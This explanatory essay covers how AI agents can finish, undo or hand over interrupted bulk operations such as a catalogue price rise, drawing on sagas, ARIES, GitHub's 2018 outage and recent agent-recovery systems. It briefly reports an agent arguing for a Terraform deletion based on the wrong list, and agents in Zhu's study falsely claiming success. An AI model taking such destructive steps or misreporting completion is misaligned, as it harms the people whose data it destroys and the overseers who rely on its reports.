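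In Xu's experiment, too, keys prevented repeats but didn't show what had happened. One of the simpler versions kept an ordinary log on disk. It repeated as many actions as the versions without a log, because nothing checked the log before the next write. It also ran at about half the speed of a similar version that kept its records in memory.

Xu's experiment doesn't test the effect of rewording, because it replays the same saved model responses every time. The harness calculates each key from an action's identifier and content, while UndoBench uses the name of the task, the tool and the details of the call. Either method can produce a new key if a restored model words an email differently. UndoBench's method would also give the same key to two intended payments of the same amount to the same person within one task.

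A key made from the operation's name and the item's number, saved with the complete request, avoids both problems. None of LIMBO, UndoBench or Xu's experiment restarts a live model with this arrangement, so its benefit after a real crash is inferred from its parts.

For the price rise, the restarted model would not need its old conversation. The harness could query the ledger and tell the model that 376,000 prices are done, 200 have an unknown outcome and 623,800 are untouched. The harness could then send the next prices from the manifest without calling the model. The model would still be useful for cases that need judgement, such as a product whose price a merchant edited during the halt.

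The final report should also come from the ledger rather than the model's memory, and it should list the unknown items separately. The report would still miss an email that the network delivered twice, because the ledger would contain one request and one success. Finding that kind of duplicate requires counting the emails at the mail service.

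## Should a halted operation be finished, undone or left as it is?

A good ledger shows which items an interrupted operation has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether to finish the rest, restore the changed items, or leave the mixture in place while they find out more. Restoring the changed items isn't automatically the safe choice, as Knight's attempted repair showed.

### What decides between them

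Whether to finish a halted operation depends mostly on why it halted. If a budget ran out or a service went down, the change is as sound as it was before, and finishing it is usually right. If the change itself is wrong, finishing spreads the mistake. It may not be clear from an alarm which has happened. A fall in sales during a price rise could mean that customers dislike the new prices, or that the checkout page has broken.

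How long the decision can wait depends on how much harm the mixed state is doing. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, while a shop can probably tolerate two sets of prices for an afternoon.

Undoing also has limits, because some effects can't be reversed and others get harder to reverse once something depends on them. Suppose the agent raised a product's price from $20 to $22, and during the halt the merchant advertises it at 15% off, or $18.70. If the agent restores the regular price to $20, $18.70 is only 6.5% off and the advertisement is false.

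For the price rise that stopped in slice 38, the choice might go like this:

| What the shop's owner finds | Choice | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The rise is right and the budget ran out | Finish | Raises the 623,800 untouched prices |
| The rise should have been 8% | Finish with a corrected list | Sets all 1,000,000 prices afresh, so a $22 product goes straight to $21.60 |
| The rise was meant for another shop | Undo | Restores the 376,200 changed prices |
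| Nobody can confirm who ordered the rise | Leave it for now | Changes nothing, but settles the unknown requests |

To undo the price rise, the agent needs the ledger and the saved old prices. Dividing every price in the catalogue by 1.1 would also cut the prices that were never raised, and it may not recover the old price even for products that did change. If the shop rounds new prices up to end in 99 cents, products that cost $19.50 and $19.99 both come to $21.99, so the old price can't be calculated from the new one. The agent should restore a price only if its version number shows that nobody has edited it since the rise.

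At 50 prices a second, undoing takes about two hours and finishing about three and a half, and the catalogue stays mixed in the meantime. A decision to leave the operation as it is needs an end date, because Stripe's older idempotency keys expire after 24 hours, Vitess allows a reversal only for the same period, and every day of waiting adds merchants' edits that someone has to respect.

### Sagas

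Many operations have several different steps, and other people can see some of them before the last one is done. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to undo such an operation without locking everything until it ends. They divide a long transaction into smaller ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits on its own. Each step Ti has a compensation Ci, a separate transaction that offsets it.

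The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps run,

T1, T2, …, Tn

or the first j steps run and their compensations follow in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

For example, if a four-step saga fails in its third step, the database rolls back that step as an ordinary transaction. The saga then runs the compensating transactions C2 and C1 to undo the second and first steps. They run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

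A compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings, a saga adds one, and other customers then add five, making 106. Writing back the old value of 100 would also erase the other customers' five bookings, so the compensation has to subtract one and leave 105. The usual advice is to set a value rather than adjust it, because setting it twice does no harm, but here the compensation has to adjust it. Subtracting one isn't idempotent, so the system needs a key or a record to make sure it happens only once.

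Sagas can also recover forwards from a save-point, where the system has saved the program's progress. If the system creates a save-point after T2 and fails during T4, it can run C3 to undo T3 and then continue from T3. With a save-point before every step, it can rerun the interrupted step and never needs a compensation. That works only if the step will eventually succeed, which it won't if the flight is full.

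Sagas give up isolation, so anyone can see the result of the first step while the second is running, and may act on it before a compensating transaction undoes it. The guarantee that a saga will either finish or be compensated also assumes that the system can determine how many steps have taken effect. It can in a single database, but after a remote service times out, that number may be unknown.

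### The step after which there is no way back

Some steps have no useful compensation. Suppose an operation changes the catalogue, updates a marketplace listing and then emails customers about the new price. Once the email is sent, the operation can only go forward. Engineers call this step the pivot. The steps before it need compensations, and any later step must be one that will eventually succeed if the agent keeps retrying it.

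The order of the steps is therefore a safety decision. If the agent sends the email first and the marketplace then rejects the new price, the agent can neither finish the operation nor undo it. If it sends the email last, it can restore both prices without having emailed any customer about the change.

Each item may have its own pivot, the point after which its changes can't be fully undone. If the agent handles one product at a time and emails that product's followers after each change, by slice 38 it has passed the pivot for 376,200 products. If it changes all the prices first and sends the emails in a second phase, every change can still be undone after a halt in the first phase.

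### Resuming an interrupted rollback

A rollback of 376,200 prices is itself a bulk operation and can halt partway. Databases have the same problem, and many handle it with versions of ARIES, a recovery method that C. Mohan, Don Haderle and colleagues at IBM published in 1992. ARIES writes each undo step to the same log as the original changes, with a pointer to the next change to undo.

Suppose a transaction raises three prices and then has to roll back, and the database crashes after two of the three undo steps:

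| Log record | Entry | Next record to undo |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Product A from $20 to $22 | |
| 2 | Product B from $30 to $33 | |
| 3 | Product C from $40 to $44 | |
| 4 | Undo of record 3, C back to $40 | 2 |
| 5 | Undo of record 2, B back to $30 | 1 |

After the restart, ARIES first repeats history by reapplying any logged change that had not reached the disk, including the undo steps in records 4 and 5. Then it follows the pointer in record 5 to record 1, restores product A and writes record 6. It never undoes an undo step, so the rollback makes progress even if the database crashes repeatedly.

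Without records 4 and 5, the rollback would have to start again from record 3. Repeating an undo is harmless when the log holds the old prices, but an agent that divides by 1.1 would reduce a $22 product to $20 and then to $18.18. With the flight bookings, a second undo would remove someone else's seat.

In ARIES, each page of data also carries the number of the last log record applied to it, so the database can check whether a change is already there. An agent restoring prices on another company's marketplace has no such number, so it has to record its intention, send the request and check the result, just as it did when raising them. It can still easily imitate Mohan's pointer by saving "restored down to item 212,400" in the ledger and continuing from there.

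### Why GitHub chose a slower recovery

In October 2018, GitHub had to choose between going back and going forward after a network fault rather than a bulk change. According to its *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the connection to its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Software then automatically moved the main databases to the West Coast.

The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West. The West Coast databases then accepted writes for nearly 40 minutes while engineers worked out what had happened. Each site had data that the other lacked, so the engineers couldn't simply switch back to the East. Staying on the West Coast databases was also a problem, because applications in the East slowed down badly when every database write had to cross the country.

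GitHub kept the West Coast writes. Reverting to the East Coast data would have been quicker but would have lost 40 minutes of users' work. GitHub instead rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups and copied the newer data into them before moving back. It also paused some features, including the notifications it sends to other companies' systems, to avoid putting more data at risk. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

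Even this recovery lost about 200,000 of the more than five million queued notifications, which expired before GitHub could send them. GitHub also had to handle the few seconds of East Coast writes separately. One of the busiest database clusters had 954 such writes, and GitHub saved the logs to work out which it could merge automatically and which it would have to discuss with users.

I find the decision convincing because users had built on the West Coast data in those 40 minutes. If the engineers had caught the switch within ten seconds, going back might well have been better. Unlike Knight, GitHub could also wait, since slow pages and stale information annoyed people but didn't destroy their code.

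### What four agent systems hold back or compensate

Several recent systems apply these ideas to AI agents. They differ mainly in whether they let an action take effect at once and offset it later, or hold it back until the whole task has succeeded.

*SagaLLM* (Edward Chang and Longling Geng, 2025) combines sagas with checks on the agents' reasoning. A language model writes a plan, a person approves it, and the model turns it into code that pairs each action with a compensation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order. This account comes from *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, who built a rival system and tested it alongside SagaLLM.

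RAC relies less on the model. Ordinary software logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries the call, then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, it undoes every call in the log. A developer can specify which tool undoes which, or RAC can use a language model to work it out.

In the test closest to a halted bulk operation, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, none of the systems succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, but neither a compensation log nor a stronger model was enough to ensure success.

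Replanning can also make the damage worse. In one scenario, permanent machine breakdowns made the task impossible. Perera and colleagues let SagaLLM run without limits, and it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because Perera and colleagues tested a version they had modified. The published code had failed when they ran it, and Chang and Geng didn't reply to their message.

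Two features of RAC would worry me in a bulk operation. It always rolls back everything, so one failure in slice 38 could reverse 376,200 correct prices. And if it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That makes sense for a command that prints text, but there is no tool to unsend an email either, so RAC could count a rollback as complete while the emails remain in customers' inboxes.

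*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by classifying each action as reversible or irreversible. Reversible actions, such as booking a hotel, run immediately and are reversed by a compensating action if the task fails. Irreversible ones, such as sending an email, are held until the whole group of actions can settle, and the agent receives only an acknowledgement that the email is queued.

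They tested the gate with a real mail and web sink in 500 trials where the task failed and the message should not have gone out:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older methods also stopped every wrong message, but they needed more custom code for the email tool. The third row shows that the results depend heavily on whoever labels the tools.

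Atomix stood out less in ordinary recovery. On 30 simulated customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each call, it finished 17 without duplicates or leftovers. Replaying from a checkpoint finished 16 that way, and the other methods finished at most two. The faults included failures during a compensation, which UndoBench did not test.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds an agent's file changes in a separate shadow copy and its outgoing actions in an "outbox". When the task is ready, the software checks all of them together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

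Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which the combination of steps was dangerous, such as summarising a log that contained a password and then sending the summary as a message. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The test measures security more than recovery, and the same team wrote both the workflows and the imitations.

Their rollback test bears more directly on halted work. In 15 trials of failed file changes, Cordon left no differences, and the agent could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the leftover files but failed in three trials because it didn't restore file permissions.

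If the price rise consisted of a local price file, a marketplace listing and an email to customers, the systems would treat it roughly as follows:

| System | Local price file | Marketplace listing | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM and RAC | Changes at once, compensation later | Changes at once, compensation later | Goes out at once |
| Atomix | Changes at once or waits, depending on the label | Changes at once, compensation later | Waits |
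| Cordon | Changes in a shadow copy | Waits | Waits |

When an agent holds an action back, it can't use the reply, such as the number of a new marketplace listing, in its next step. Releasing a million held emails is also a bulk operation, and it can stop after 400,000. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first of two irreversible actions goes out and the second keeps failing, their software can only record what happened. After a crash, if Cordon finds that a task had executed some commands but can't prove how far they got, it requests a manual review.

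### What an aborted workflow leaves behind

An operation can leave unwanted effects even if every tool call succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 trip budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable and the customer has paid €900 for a trip that won't happen.

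They list eight such faults, including duplicate and missing effects. Four of them explain what can remain after an agent gives up on a task or tries to undo it:

| What remains | Example | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect with no working compensation | The non-refundable flight | Getting both prices before buying either |
| A compensation for something that never happened | A refund for a payment that didn't go through | Finding out what happened to the payment first |
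| Another action that relied on the cancelled one | Invitations naming a room the agent has released | Sending them only when the room is final |
| A reaction by somebody outside the system | A supplier who has started work on a withdrawn offer | Keeping the offer private until it is final |

Of these errors, an unwarranted refund is the one a cautious agent can most easily cause. When a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it issues a refund to be safe and the payment had failed, the shop gives away money. Undoing the price rise carries a similar risk. For the 200 prices whose requests timed out, restoring without checking is safe only if the agent writes the saved old price and no delayed request can still arrive afterwards. Dividing the current prices by 1.1 would leave some too low, because not all of them were raised.

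Trofimov and Novikov compared six agent systems, including RAC, Atomix and Cordon, with their list. They concluded that no system covers the whole list and none controls how outsiders react. They judged the systems by their published descriptions and didn't run them.

The Model Context Protocol has no field for naming the tool that reverses an action, and RAC proposes adding one. Even the hints that the protocol already supports are often missing. In a survey of 98,291 tools, one publisher accounts for 45% of the tools and fills in every field, but 47% of the rest carry no hints at all. An agent that has to undo somebody else's half-finished work will therefore often have to infer the right compensating action from a tool's name and description.

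### Choosing the next step with incomplete evidence

After a halt, an agent often has several reasonable options for each unfinished item: check, wait, resend, compensate, work on something else or ask a person. Waiting for one answer may use up the time another task needs, and a key may expire during the wait. Zhu and colleagues treat the choice as a planning problem.

Their software keeps a list of every state the services could be in, given the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would cause new harm in even one of those states, however unlikely, and a planner then chooses among the remaining actions. The software certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every state still on the list and will still hold after any late requests arrive. For the 200 uncertain prices, a search that shows $22 wouldn't be enough if an earlier restore request might still arrive.

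In each of 58 matched pairs of runs, a small open model (gpt-oss-20b or GLM-4.7-Flash) received only the evidence in one run and the evidence plus this planner's suggested next action in the other. Thirty runs with the advice ended in a certified completion, compared with 9 without it, and the run without advice did not do better in any pair. Excluding the four runs in each group that needed no action, the models completed 26 of 54 runs with advice and 5 of 54 without. False claims of success also fell from 218 to 76 with the advice.

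However, Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a complete model of the simulated services, including every possible sequence of future replies and delays and the probability of each. No real payment service publishes such a model. The researchers had also used the same types of task while developing the planner.

It isn't clear that planning caused the improvement. In a separate test of 37 situations, without language models, the planner and three simpler methods, including one that looks for informative checks first, each completed 28. The planner saved 4 of 192 units of simulated fees compared with one set of rules, but took about 9.5 seconds to make its decisions, while the rules took 0.14. No model received advice from the simpler rules, so much of the improvement may come from getting any sensible suggestion. For a shop, the obvious first step would be to try a short list of rules for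 each service.

### Can compensation undo anything?

Compensation, as Garcia-Molina and Salem describe it, undoes the meaning of a step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. A refund leaves the charge on the customer's statement, and a correction doesn't make anyone forget the first email. A critic could therefore call the name misleading, because compensation takes a new action rather than reversing the old one.

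The objection is strongest where the harm leaves no record. If a shop wrongly raises prices by 10%, it can refund $2 to everyone who bought a $20 product for $22, but it can't compensate the people who saw the higher price and left, because it doesn't know who they are. The refunds also incur processing fees, confuse customers and risk paying somebody twice.

In Atomix's test, compensation alone let 400 of 500 unwanted messages out, which supports the critic. Compensation is therefore a poor plan for an action that could have waited. But some actions can't wait. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for its user can learn the other side's reaction only by sending an offer, and that withdrawing the offer later is then the best available remedy.

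Once the effect exists, the critic's point is much weaker, because the choice is then between compensating and doing nothing. A $2 refund is clearly better for the customer than no refund. The answer is less obvious for an email. If a wrong announcement has reached 40,000 of 100,000 customers, a correction should go only to those 40,000, because it would confuse the other 60,000. If the mistake was trivial, it may be better for everyone not to send a correction.

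It's more accurate to treat a compensation as a new action that needs its own permission, key and ledger entry. The final status should be "charged and refunded" rather than "rolled back", so that someone checking the accounts a month later can see why there are two transactions.

### When to hand over to a person

Some cases have no safe automatic answer. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent couldn't look up whether its request had worked, and no method reached a certified completion in any of the task's three versions. Overall, each of the four active methods handed over 6 of the 37 situations and left 3 more unresolved. Those shouldn't count as failures of judgement, since continuing would have meant guessing.

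An agent is right to hand the decision to a person who can supply something it lacks. The person may be able to get more information, for example by phoning the marketplace to ask whether it received a request. They may have the authority to approve $50,000 in refunds. Or they may know what somebody wanted, such as whether a merchant who set a price of $18 during the halt meant it as a temporary sale. A person with only the same evidence as the agent would also have to guess.

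Suspicion of the agent is another good reason. Grigorev's agent argued logically for its Terraform deletion, but it was working from the wrong list.

Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the person who takes over the exact requests, the known effects, the possibilities that remain open, the work still to be done, the next actions allowed and the resources already used. For the price rise, the handover note could include the ledger's counts, the original keys for the uncertain requests and the times when those keys expire.

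A handover also needn't stop the whole operation. If the price rise itself is sound, the agent can raise the untouched prices while a person looks into the 200 uncertain ones. It should stop completely only if the doubt is about the rise itself, such as whether anyone authorised it.
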